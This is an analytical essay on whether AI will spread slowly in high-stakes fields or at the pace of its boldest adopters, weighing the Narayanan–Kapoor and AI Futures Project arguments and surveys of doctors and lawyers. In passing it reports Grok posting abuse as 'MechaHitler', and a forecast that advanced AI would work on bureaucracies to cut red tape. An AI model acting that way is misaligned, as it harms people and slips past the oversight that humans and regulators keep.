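# Will safety concerns slow the spread of advanced AI, or will the most aggressive adopters set the pace?

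## What the two sides claim

Diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through a society, took decades for electricity and computers. Since the spring of 2025, two groups of writers have disagreed about whether artificial intelligence will spread as slowly, especially in high-stakes domains such as medicine, law and driving, where an error can deprive someone of health, liberty, money or life. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect safety concerns and the resulting regulation to keep AI's spread slow in these domains. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, expect the boldest users to set the pace.

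A single hospital can supply evidence for both sides. Suppose it wants software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The medical director attends long meetings, signs a contract worth millions, hires specialists to connect the software to the hospital's systems and sends the doctors on training courses. It may be years before the software issues its first alert. Meanwhile, one of those doctors enters a patient's treatment plan into ChatGPT and asks whether anything looks dangerous or missing. Alexander drew nearly the same contrast in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), based partly on his own experience. He reported that he and a growing number of his colleagues in the San Francisco Bay Area regularly check their plans this way.

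The sepsis software is an institutional deployment, a tool that an organisation has formally bought, tested and put into service. The doctor's habit is informal use, which the employer has not bought, approved or recorded, and the tool is a general chatbot, which nobody built or approved for one profession. Informal use also happens outside medicine. In the comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, a reader with a job close to the public sector described an office that blocks the ordinary chatbots and offers a more limited official one. The reader used Claude on a personal laptop to look at some public data for work and saved about half an hour. This is one anonymous anecdote, but it shows why the two sides can disagree about the same workplace. AI may be everywhere if you count the people who use it, even though it has barely arrived if you count only the approved tools.

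### Invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion, deployment

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, splits the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Innovation is building products and applications from those methods. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption grows, and it can require changes in how organisations work, in social norms and in law. In slides of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan gives an example from programming, where the language model is the method, an AI code editor is the product, and early adoption is individuals making simple apps for themselves.

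The stages matter because they can move at different speeds. A hospital can take ten years to adopt a breakthrough that a laboratory made in a week.

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between diffusion and deployment, which means making a capability available to users, whether or not they use it. Deployment used to be slow too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the dial-up internet of the 1990s, when people waited for computer prices to fall and had often practiced at work or at a friend's house before buying one. Today a developer can release a new model to hundreds of millions of chatbot users almost at once. In a follow-up on their newsletter, which is also called AI as Normal Technology, they warned against mistaking this for rapid spread. "Deployment is not diffusion", they wrote; what matters is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. A count of users doesn't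 measure intensity of use, which is how often, how long and for which tasks people use a tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example was the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. This strongly illustrates the slogan, but by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI built GPT-5 to switch between models automatically. Caution can hardly explain the earlier neglect if a software update was enough to end it, though other gaps between what people can use and what they do use last for decades.

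The two also concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it makes diffusion feel much faster, because everyone who hears of a new use has to decide at once whether to adopt it. They argue that people usually decide against it.

### The exchange, April 2025 to 2026

In early April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, improve rapidly and become far more capable than any human within a few years. The project offered it as a forecast and did not endorse the choices people make in it, as *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an outside commentary by Second Thoughts, stresses. Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" about two weeks later. The timing was a coincidence, since they had tied publication to a symposium at the Knight Institute, but readers took the two texts as rivals and their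 authors became each other's foils.

Narayanan and Kapoor counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they did not mean minor. They offered the phrase "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription to treat it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expected the large economic and social effects to unfold over decades.

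Alexander replied in the summer for the AI Futures Project, disputing six of the essay's theses, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn much of their evidence from software that predicts crime, insurance losses or sepsis. Alexander thought this evidence was outdated because it reflected the 2010s, when such programs were the most useful AI available and only institutions could install them. He thought they had looked at the most conservative actors, whereas "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive". The most aggressive adopters are the people or organisations willing to use AI earliest and with the fewest checks.

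His summary of the essay was not entirely fair. He said people will be so concerned about safety that they may take decades to become willing to use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that only for highly consequential tasks. For other tasks, they expected delay because people need time to change their habits, firms need time to reorganise, and much of what an organisation knows isn't written down. Millions of programmers using AI all day would therefore weaken their argument about habits, but not their argument about safety.

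Narayanan and Kapoor responded on 9 September 2025 with "A guide to understanding AI as normal technology", the newsletter piece that contains the line about deployment. They declined to answer Alexander's reply point by point because they felt that it mostly "talks past us", but they did discuss doctors' use of AI. They pointed out that surveys finding that a majority of doctors use AI include those who use it to transcribe dictated notes. They did not object to doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. They called this a more serious use than transcription but "still well-founded", since even an unreliable system can help to catch errors. Alexander's strongest example, the doctor who types in a treatment plan, is therefore very close to a use they consider reasonable. They deny only that such doctors are about to hand their decisions over to AI.

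The guide also shows that much of the disagreement is about matters other than hospitals. Alexander's most basic reason for expecting rapid change is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this process to produce superintelligence, because they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems themselves. They add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI developers achieve recursive self-improvement.

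Two months later, on 12 November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) listed eleven points of agreement in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The colleagues were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had co-written *AI 2027*; their co-author Alexander did not sign. The statement grew out of a July workshop whose participants had tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near term. All five signatories accepted that AI is a normal technology before "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper). Until then, they expected AI to spread through the economy fairly gradually, as industries hand over tasks once they are convinced that the systems are reliable enough. They also accepted that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if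 it were built and deployed within a decade, but they disagreed about how likely that is. Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought that nobody could build it without long feedback from use in the real world.

This concession matters more to the question of who sets the pace than it may seem. Industries that hand over tasks to AI as they become convinced it is reliable are behaving much as Narayanan and Kapoor said they would. But the concession covers only delegated tasks. A doctor who consults a chatbot hands over nothing, so Alexander's point about informal use still stands.

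Neither side had moved far by 2026, but both had become more precise. In February Narayanan and Kapoor, with Stephan Rabanser, published a paper, listed among their work in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that tries to measure the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk published in the same newsletter, restated the stages with electricity as the model. The speaker took recursive self-improvement seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it". In May the journalist Derek Thompson still treated the matter as open, taking whether AI is normal as his fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026).

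In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander gave a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2034. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a less demanding standard than the joint statement's. He also estimated the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of those jobs, giving a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He started from the personal computer, which he reckoned took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most jobs, and halved that figure because AI has so far spread faster. Regulation was his main reason for thinking that the gap might be long. He called it a very strong argument and attributed to it almost all of the probability of a gap longer than ten years.

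Adding Alexander's two median estimates puts AI in half of knowledge-work jobs somewhere in the 2040s. This is a crude calculation that he does not make himself, but the result is close to a timescale of decades. He differs from Narayanan and Kapoor on what happens in the years before then. He gives even odds that AI will take less than four years to go from doing most knowledge work to surpassing the greatest human experts, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman systems exist before ordinary ones have finished spreading.

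### The positions in brief

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people and institutions adopt AI slowly where errors are costly, because they cannot foresee how a complex system will fail and because regulation often enforces their caution. They think AI will still transform the economy, but over decades, as organisations, habits and laws adapt. They expect capabilities to keep rising, perhaps indefinitely, and their argument does not depend on a halt in technical progress. They said that a disappointing new model should not convert anyone to their view.

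The AI Futures Project argues that AI spreads as fast as its boldest users adopt it, because a general chatbot needs no procurement and hardly any installation. It says professionals in medicine and law already use AI without waiting for their institutions. It expects some users to lag, as with every technology, but thinks they matter less than early use inside AI companies, governments and armed forces. It also expects that once AI can do AI research, its developers will have systems that can overcome many of the remaining barriers.

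Each position has a weakness in its wording. Narayanan and Kapoor say theirs is as much a prescription as a prediction, so evidence of reckless use would count against the prediction but not the advice. On the other side, the claim that the most aggressive adopters "set the pace" may mean only that they start early, which is true almost by definition, or that they push everyone else to follow, by outcompeting them or by proving that the technology works. Only the second reading conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor, and supporting it requires evidence about cautious adopters as well as aggressive ones.

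### Three questions for the evidence

Alexander's case begins with the number of professionals who use AI. Surveys are the obvious way to get this number, but a doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan and one whose software types up dictated notes can both say they use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their reply on how much people use AI and for what. If most use is brief or mundane, a high number of users is weak evidence about AI's use in risky tasks. Alexander reasonably objects to measuring adoption in minutes. The average person, he observes, spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a single chatbot session could settle a government's tariff rates. A measure of adoption has to account for both the hours of use and the stakes of the task.

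Safety concerns may not be what holds back the rest. Some professionals do not use AI at all, and nearly all keep it away from certain tasks. They may fear errors or liability, or the law may forbid them to use it. They may also find the tools useless, have had no training, or never have thought to try them. These explanations lead to different forecasts, but the absence of AI from a hospital does not show which one is right. If the main obstacles are fear and legal limits, AI will spread through medicine and law about as fast as it becomes dependable and regulators become satisfied. If the tools are clumsy, a better product could increase use within months, as GPT-5 did for thinking models. If work is slow to reorganise, adoption may take decades for reasons that have little to do with safety.

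## The arguments for slow and for fast diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue first that the need for testing slows diffusion. Before a hospital or a court can trust a model with a risky decision, someone has to test it under the conditions in which people will use it, and the more complex the model, the harder it is to anticipate all those conditions. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on an earlier paper, for which they collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do or what will happen to them. Most of these systems rely on decades-old statistics, usually a regression with a few hand-picked inputs. More complex methods are rare, and they found no transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots.

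Those who expect slow diffusion name safety as a major reason. An official can look at a regression with six inputs and see what drives the score, but a model with hundreds of inputs can rely on something that exists only in the test data. One sepsis predictor looked accurate for this reason until hospitals began using it. Even well-funded developers miss problems that seem obvious afterwards. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns.

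Developers usually fix what testing missed by releasing a product, watching it fail and improving it. That cycle is quick when failures are harmless. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and, according to Second Thoughts, surpassed every human player after three hours of training. Driverless cars improve through a similar cycle, in which better software allows more realistic driving, which yields better data. But because a crash can kill someone, developers had to expand each round cautiously, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor see a milder form of the same limit in customer service and travel booking, where a company can hardly let software learn by making mistakes on thousands of real orders.

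Regulation then makes caution mandatory. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk AI. This step bears most directly on Alexander's claim, because a rule that binds every hospital leaves less room for any of them to adopt AI aggressively. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect regulators to catch up with new risky uses. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading.

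The collection of 50 systems is weaker support for this argument than it looks. If a complex model predicts reoffending no better than a simple one, a court has no reason to switch, even if it isn't worried about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that their evidence is consistent with strong safety limits, and they ask for more research into the causes of the lag.

### The capability-reliability gap

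They have since produced better evidence about current systems. Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a system is dependable. Suppose two systems each fail on 10% of tasks. If one fails only on one recognisable kind of task, a person can do those tasks and leave the rest to the machine. If the other fails at random, somebody has to check everything.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the gap in AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They borrowed four standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it still works when conditions or wording change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed. Safety, defined narrowly, is how much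 harm its failures do.

In *New Paper*, the newsletter post introducing their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe testing 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over 18 months. They used two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one that simulates customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made the agents' tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy improved substantially over the 18 months, but reliability improved only modestly. Most agents handled crashed servers well but did much worse when the instructions were reworded. On one of the two sets, most agents were no better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

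The team later found a mistake in its measure of consistency, which gave zero to any task on which even one run differed from the others. The original scores of 30% to 75% were therefore too low. The corrected score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Under this formula, the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* score between 0.55 and 0.87.

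The correction weakens the finding but does not reverse it. The tracker includes newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on the general-assistant tasks. The tracker's most accurate agent solves 80% of tasks, but given one task it solved and one it failed, the probability that it was more confident about the solved one is only 54%, compared with 50% by chance.

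This evidence has limits. Developers have released stronger models since the latest ones on the tracker. The team also designed its measures so that a gain in accuracy would not automatically raise reliability scores. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, and the tracker's least accurate agent, which solves one task in six, scores 0.69 for overall reliability, compared with 0.87 for the best. Some of the lag may therefore come from how the team chose to measure reliability.

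Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that unpredictable failures might stop mattering once they are rare enough. They think this would require accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised high-stakes work, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. They note that extending the recent trend in a straight line gives perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Their expectation is plausible and would be familiar to engineers in other fields, but for AI it is still a guess.

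The AI Futures Project's forecasters hold similar views about the near future. In their joint statement, Kapoor and colleagues all accepted that in 2029 AI might still be unusable where people need very high assurance, and that an agent asked to book a flight to Paris might still sometimes fail spectacularly. They also agreed that AI will be reliable enough to be useful wherever a person can reasonably check the work. Rabanser and colleagues call checked use augmentation and unchecked use automation. The gap between AI's usefulness with and without checking is a strong reason to expect slow automation of risky tasks, but a much weaker reason to expect doctors to stop asking chatbots for a second opinion.

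### Why a chatbot needs nobody's permission

Alexander and his AI Futures Project colleagues base their case mostly on this second kind of use. A chatbot takes questions in ordinary language, so a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal. Her firm doesn't have to buy or connect anything and may never know she uses it. Alexander and his colleagues observe that millions of people use AI voluntarily, often against company policy, and that professionals who avoid AI cannot stop their clients from using it. They quote a popular Reddit post that calls ChatGPT "a shockingly good doctor".

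Developers can also be aggressive in releasing AI. Shortly before Alexander and his colleagues began their reply, the social network X released what they describe as an untested update to its chatbot, Grok. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took it down, and millions of people continued to ask it factual questions after it came back. The episode is good evidence that users will tolerate a serious failure, but questions on a social network are mostly low-stakes uses, where Narayanan and Kapoor never expected safety to be the main obstacle.

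Alexander and his colleagues are not very concerned about slow adopters. They note that some government archives still have not moved to computers, but that the archivists answer, several levels up, to someone who won an election by being good at Twitter. A forecast based on such powerful early users would hold even if hospitals were very slow to adopt AI.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a similar but blunter objection, that slow adoption by institutions is a fact about the institutions and weak evidence about the technology. It also suggests that search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread widely within years, are closer comparisons than the personal computer. This seems right about how remarkable AI is, but it is weaker support for the claim that AI will spread quickly through medicine, where patients who need surgery still have to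 deal with a hospital. The critique indirectly concedes this when it judges Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

Those who expect fast diffusion also dispute the argument about slow learning. Teenagers usually learn to drive within months of occasional practice, and some drive tolerably after 10 to 20 hours. Alexander and his colleagues think that if AI needs far more practice, it is probably because it learns less from each example, and they see no reason why that should remain true. If they are right, the need for decades of trial and improvement is a limitation of today's methods. They add that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, a vast amount of material for a system that learned efficiently.

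This is a good reply about learning, but developers also have to prove that a system is safe, and better learning doesn't shorten that proof by much. If a regulator wants to be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, the developer has to show about 3,000 representative cases without a failure. For a limit of one failure in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 cases. Teenagers don't have to meet this requirement because society already knows roughly how often new drivers crash and has decided to accept it.

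A chatbot could work through 300,000 cases in a morning, so getting through them need not take years. But someone has to know whether each answer was right. In chess, the result is available at once. A doctor may need months to learn whether a treatment worked and may never learn whether the alternative would have worked better. This cycle of answering and checking could become much faster in fields where people can check answers easily, such as programming, and stay slow in much of medicine.

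### The fastest, the average and the slowest

The argument for fast diffusion rests mostly on Alexander's claim that the boldest users set the pace. Whether this is true depends on which outcome you care about. In a 1983 paper on public goods, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that individual contributions can determine a shared outcome. If the people of a low-lying island each build a stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods, which he called a weakest-link case. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves everyone, so the best shot determines the outcome. In the ordinary case, which falls between these two, everybody's contributions add up.

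Some consequences of AI are best-shot cases, which need only one adopter. If one laboratory uses AI to find a drug, the drug exists, however many other laboratories ignored the technology. The same is true of bad outcomes. Alexander and his colleagues give the example of the American tariffs of April 2025, which they suspect a government official worked out with a chatbot. The government denies it. If they are right, one person's use of a chatbot affected most of world trade, however cautious other officials were. The central actors in their scenario are another example, since a single company that automated its own research could change things for everyone else.

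When people talk about how widely AI has spread, they mean totals such as the share of patients whose treatment involves it, or the share of legal work or working hours done with it. The most aggressive adopters can add only their own portion to these totals, and the rest depends on everyone else.

Many processes in medicine and law are closer to the weakest-link case. Suppose a lawsuit takes a year, and the lawyers spend ten weeks of it drafting documents. If AI cut the drafting time to zero, the suit would still take more than nine months, because the parties would still be waiting for a court date. If AI removes a fraction s of the time a process takes, the process can run at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast, which is about 1.24 times for the lawsuit. Economists who study growth call the remaining tasks bottlenecks or weak links. These tasks can become more important as AI improves, because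 they make up a growing share of the remaining time and cost.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor report repeatedly finding that AI speeds up parts of the work that weren't bottlenecks, because earlier software had already captured most of the available gains. The bottlenecks tend to be regulation or other external constraints, which can be long-lasting. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. *YLS AI policy and the legal system*, a set of slides, applies the same reasoning to law, where human involvement would limit the gains from AI to the speed at which people work.

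The AI Futures forecasters who signed the joint statement accept, for now, the weakest-link argument that when AI takes over one part of AI research, some other part will hold up the whole. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about a system that can do every part, which they think would leave no human task as a bottleneck. Alexander and his colleagues also expect such systems to help with outside obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is hard to test before such a system exists. Because their most dramatic predictions rest on such a system, they don't depend on doctors and lawyers adopting AI quickly, and fast adoption in those professions is not much evidence for them.

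### When competition removes the laggards

Bold adopters could still set the pace if they forced others to follow. Second Thoughts suggests that nimble startups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could do this by outcompeting more careful rivals. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post, adds that if a few new firms use AI heavily and take most of the customers, a count of firms or workers would show low adoption even though those firms already served most of the market.

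For this to happen, customers have to notice that the bold firm is better or cheaper and be able to switch to it, and newcomers have to be able to enter the market. Software and advertising come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Even then it can take a long time, and the same post mentions that very productive and very unproductive firms often survive side by side in one industry. Its example of a possible upset is a writer who used Claude to make better charts than New Zealand's official statistics agency. But that won't put the agency out of business, because it has a legal role and a public budget, and it is the only body that can produce many of the numbers.

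Many high-stakes services have similar protection from competition. A patient in an ambulance doesn't compare hospitals, and a defendant with a court-appointed lawyer takes the one on offer. Licences keep out newcomers who might compete by using AI more freely. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that rules against practising law without a licence, and rules about which kinds of business may provide legal services, could prevent consumers from getting legal help from AI. Liability also favours cautious professionals. If a patient sues, a doctor who did what most doctors do is easier to defend than one who relied on an unusual tool. In such markets, competition can work against the most aggressive adopters if one disaster costs them more than they earned from a year of extra speed.

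But licensing protects lawyers only from competition by non-lawyers. Two licensed firms on opposite sides of a case still compete, and if one uses AI to file twice as many motions, the other has to answer them. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026), a notice of Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan's paper, lists these adversarial dynamics among the bottlenecks. So AI could spread fast among litigators, with the most aggressive firms setting the pace, while clients pay about the same for about the same results. This would partly support Alexander on speed and Narayanan and Kapoor on effects.

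Uber shows that protection can fail too. Licences protected taxi drivers only until passengers could summon an unlicensed driver with a phone. Patients and clients can already ask a chatbot for advice in much the same way, and no professional body can stop them all. But a chatbot can't sign a prescription or appear in court, so the protection is stronger for acts that the law reserves for professionals than for advice.

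### A hundred clinicians

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Of 100 clinicians who each see 100 patients a month, 10 use AI in half their cases, 60 use it in one case out of 20, and 30 never use it.

| Group | Clinicians | Share of own cases with AI | Cases with AI per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldest | 10 | 50% | 500 |
| Occasional | 60 | 5% | 300 |
| Never | 30 | 0% | 0 |
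| All | 100 | 8% | 800 |

In a survey, 70% of these clinicians would say they use AI, while records of their 10,000 cases would show AI use in 800, or 8%. The ten boldest clinicians account for most of that use, with 500 of the 800 cases.

The ten boldest clinicians can't raise the overall share of cases involving AI much further by themselves. If they used AI for every patient, the share would rise from 8% to 13%. The other 90 clinicians would then have to use it in about 44% of their cases for AI to reach half of all cases. If the ten instead used the time they save to see twice as many patients, with AI still in half their cases, the share would rise to about 12%, provided patients were free to switch clinicians.

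The number of cases is a crude measure, though. If the 500 cases were letters to insurers and the 300 were difficult diagnoses, the occasional users would be the ones taking risks. Alexander's objection to measuring adoption in minutes applies here too, because one question at the right moment can matter more than a month of dictation. To settle the argument about high-stakes use, you would want to count the cases in which the AI's answer could have changed what happened to the patient.

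### The Bass model

The example is a snapshot, and the disagreement is about speed. Diffusion usually follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a long flattening. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published the best-known equation for such curves in 1969 to forecast sales of durable consumer goods:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted by time t, and dF/dt is the speed at which that share grows. 1 − F is the share who have not yet adopted. The coefficient p measures the pull to adopt that doesn't depend on other users, for example from advertising or curiosity. The coefficient q measures imitation, the pull that grows as more people adopt. At the start F is zero, so only p drives adoption. Later qF drives most of it, until growth slows because few people are left to adopt.

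The most aggressive adopters are mostly counted in p, so a larger p represents more of them. Adoption is fastest at time ln(q/p)/(p + q). With time in years, q at 0.38 and p at 0.01, the peak comes after about 9.3 years. If p triples to 0.03, the peak comes after about 6.2 years, and the date at which 90% of eventual adopters have adopted moves from about year 15 to about year 12. More aggressive adopters therefore bring both dates forward by about three years, which counts in Alexander's favour.

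Pioneers have little effect on the slope of the curve. Adoption peaks at a rate of (p + q)²/4q, which is about 10% of eventual adopters a year with the lower p and 11% with the higher. Doubling q while leaving p at 0.01 brings the peak forward to about 5.6 years and nearly doubles the peak rate, to about 20% a year. In this model, everyone else's readiness to copy (q) matters more than the number of pioneers (p), and the slow side's arguments about liability and reliability are largely arguments that q is low in high-stakes domains.

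ChatGPT's early growth illustrates the difference between p and q. It reached 100 million users in about two months, a figure enthusiasts often cite. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that it seems to have taken another year to reach 200 million. They think the first users were curious people trying a much-discussed product, which would indicate a high p but little about q.

The equation leaves out much that both sides care about. F counts adopters, so all 70 users among the hundred clinicians would count the same, and nobody in the model gives up a tool after trying it. The number of eventual adopters is also fixed, although a law reserving certain decisions for humans would lower it and a better product could raise it.

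Most importantly, the model holds p and q fixed. In reality, the boldest users can raise or lower q for everyone else. If their patients do well, colleagues follow sooner. If an early user causes a scandal, colleagues may hold back and regulators may step in, as they did after the Flash Crash. The most aggressive adopters would then strongly influence the pace by slowing it down.

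## Surveys of doctors, lawyers and other professionals

Alexander and his colleagues argued in their reply for the AI Futures Project that professionals don't wait for permission to use AI. As evidence, they wrote that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and that AI adoption among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. Both figures come from real surveys, but the first covers only doctors who already used chatbots, and the second includes many people who had barely started using AI.

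### Who the 76% were

The 76% figure comes from a 2024 poll by Fierce Healthcare, a trade news outlet, and Sermo, a social network for physicians. The poll had 107 respondents, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024). It included only physicians who already used general-purpose language models, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024). The 76% is therefore the share of chatbot-using doctors who used chatbots for clinical decisions.

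The share of all doctors is 76% multiplied by the share who used a chatbot at all, which the pollsters didn't measure. epocrates mentions another survey, by the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer, in which 40% of American physicians felt ready to use generative AI while treating patients. If 40% did use it, the figure for all doctors would be about 30%, but feeling ready isn't the same as using it. With only 107 answers, chance alone could move the 76% by about eight points either way, even if the pollsters had picked their doctors at random.

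Alexander said the number matched his own experience, but his colleagues work in the Bay Area, near much of the AI industry, and are probably keener on chatbots than most doctors.

The poll is more useful for showing what doctors who use chatbots do with them. More than 60% checked drug interactions with tools like ChatGPT, more than half used them for help with diagnosis, 70% for patient education, and nearly half for paperwork. These doctors were asking medical questions, as Alexander claimed, but 97% said they vetted the answers in some way, mostly with the reference software that doctors already use to support decisions.

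Surveys outside the United States suggest a much lower figure for doctors in general. PC Gamer's *New study claims up to 20% of local doctors in the UK* describes a poll that asked 1,006 British general practitioners, all members of an online network for doctors, whether they had "ever used" any of several chatbots to help with any aspect of clinical practice. Only 20% said yes, even though a single try would count, and 16% named ChatGPT. The poll is old, since it listed Google Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024.

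Elsevier, a scientific publisher, ran a larger and newer survey in 2025, covering 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries. According to FOX 13's *Americans using AI to diagnose health issues, study finds*, the share using AI had nearly doubled in a year, and most of them used general products such as ChatGPT rather than medical tools. Fewer than one in five used AI to support clinical decisions. So Alexander was right that general chatbots reached doctors before specialised software did, but the 76% figure was probably several times too high for the profession as a whole.

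### From 19% to 79%

The legal figures come from the *2023 Legal Trends Report* by Clio, a Canadian company that sells software for running law firms. Clio surveyed 1,446 American legal professionals, including paralegals and administrators as well as lawyers, between 31 May and 20 July 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Nineteen per cent said they were using AI "in some form". The most common use was legal research, at 9%, followed by drafting documents, at 7%.

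A year later, Clio surveyed 1,028 legal professionals, again including support staff, and 79% said they used AI "in some capacity". Clio's *Highlights from the Legal Trends Report* puts the share who had adopted it widely or universally at 25%. LawNext's *AI Adoption by Legal Professionals Jumps from 19% to 79%* (2024), whose headline the AI Futures Project repeated almost word for word, gives the full breakdown:

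| Extent of AI adoption, Clio 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Universal | 8% |
| Wide | 17% |
| Partial | 21% |
| Minimal | 34% |

More than two-fifths of the 79% had adopted AI only minimally. It also isn't clear whether the figure is a share of people or of firms. The headline of Clio's press release, *AI-powered legal practices surge*, is about adoption in "law firms", while the first point beneath it is about "legal professionals". A ten-person firm where one paralegal sometimes asks ChatGPT to tidy a letter could count as an adopter if the unit is firms, even though nine of its staff would count as non-users if the unit is people.

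A rise of 60 points is too big to be chance, so lawyers clearly took up AI quickly, but it is less certain when they did. 8am, another legal software company, has been asking legal professionals whether they use general-purpose generative AI for work. The share who did was 27% in 2024, 31% in 2025 and 69% in 2026, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). Clio's figure for 2024 was 79%. Its question covered AI of any kind, which probably explains some of the gap. But each series also has one very large jump, and the two jumps are more than a year apart.

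Alexander and his colleagues wrote that all the numbers they cited were "the lowest they will ever be". This hasn't quite held up for lawyers. In Clio's *2025 Legal Trends Report* (2025), the overall share using AI was 79% again. The share using AI built for legal work had fallen from 58% to 40%, while the share using a general chatbot had risen from about a third to nearly half. The flat overall figure counts against the expectation that the number of users will keep climbing, but the shift fits Alexander's deeper point rather well, because lawyers were turning to tools that weren't built for them.

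The AI Futures Project also cited surveys of programmers and government employees. In one by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 62% said they already used AI to help them code and another 14% planned to start soon. In the other, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The government figure is better evidence than either of the headline figures because it excludes people who only tried a chatbot once, but it doesn't show whether employees were drafting policy or rewording emails.

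### The American Medical Association's surveys

The best-known figures on American doctors come from the American Medical Association, their largest professional body, which has asked about AI in three surveys. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, it surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. ("Augmented intelligence" is the association's preferred name for AI.) According to the summary, over 80% of respondents use AI in their work, double the share in 2023.

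The chart behind this claim has a different label, "any awareness or use", and shows 81%. The association gave doctors a list of 17 uses of AI and asked which they had incorporated into their practice. Seventy-two per cent chose at least one. The 81% also includes the 9% who were uncertain which of these uses their practice offered. The remaining 19% reported none.

The same habit inflated the previous survey. In the American Medical Association's *AMA Augmented Intelligence Research* (2025), which covers 1,183 doctors surveyed in November 2024, the association announced that 66% used AI, up from 38% in August 2023. It called this growth unusually fast for healthcare. In the 2026 document it split the 66% into 48% who used AI and 18% who were uncertain. On the narrower definition, the three figures are:

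| Survey | Uses AI | Uncertain | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 38% | not asked | 62% |
| November 2024 | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| January–February 2026 | 72% | 9% | 19% |

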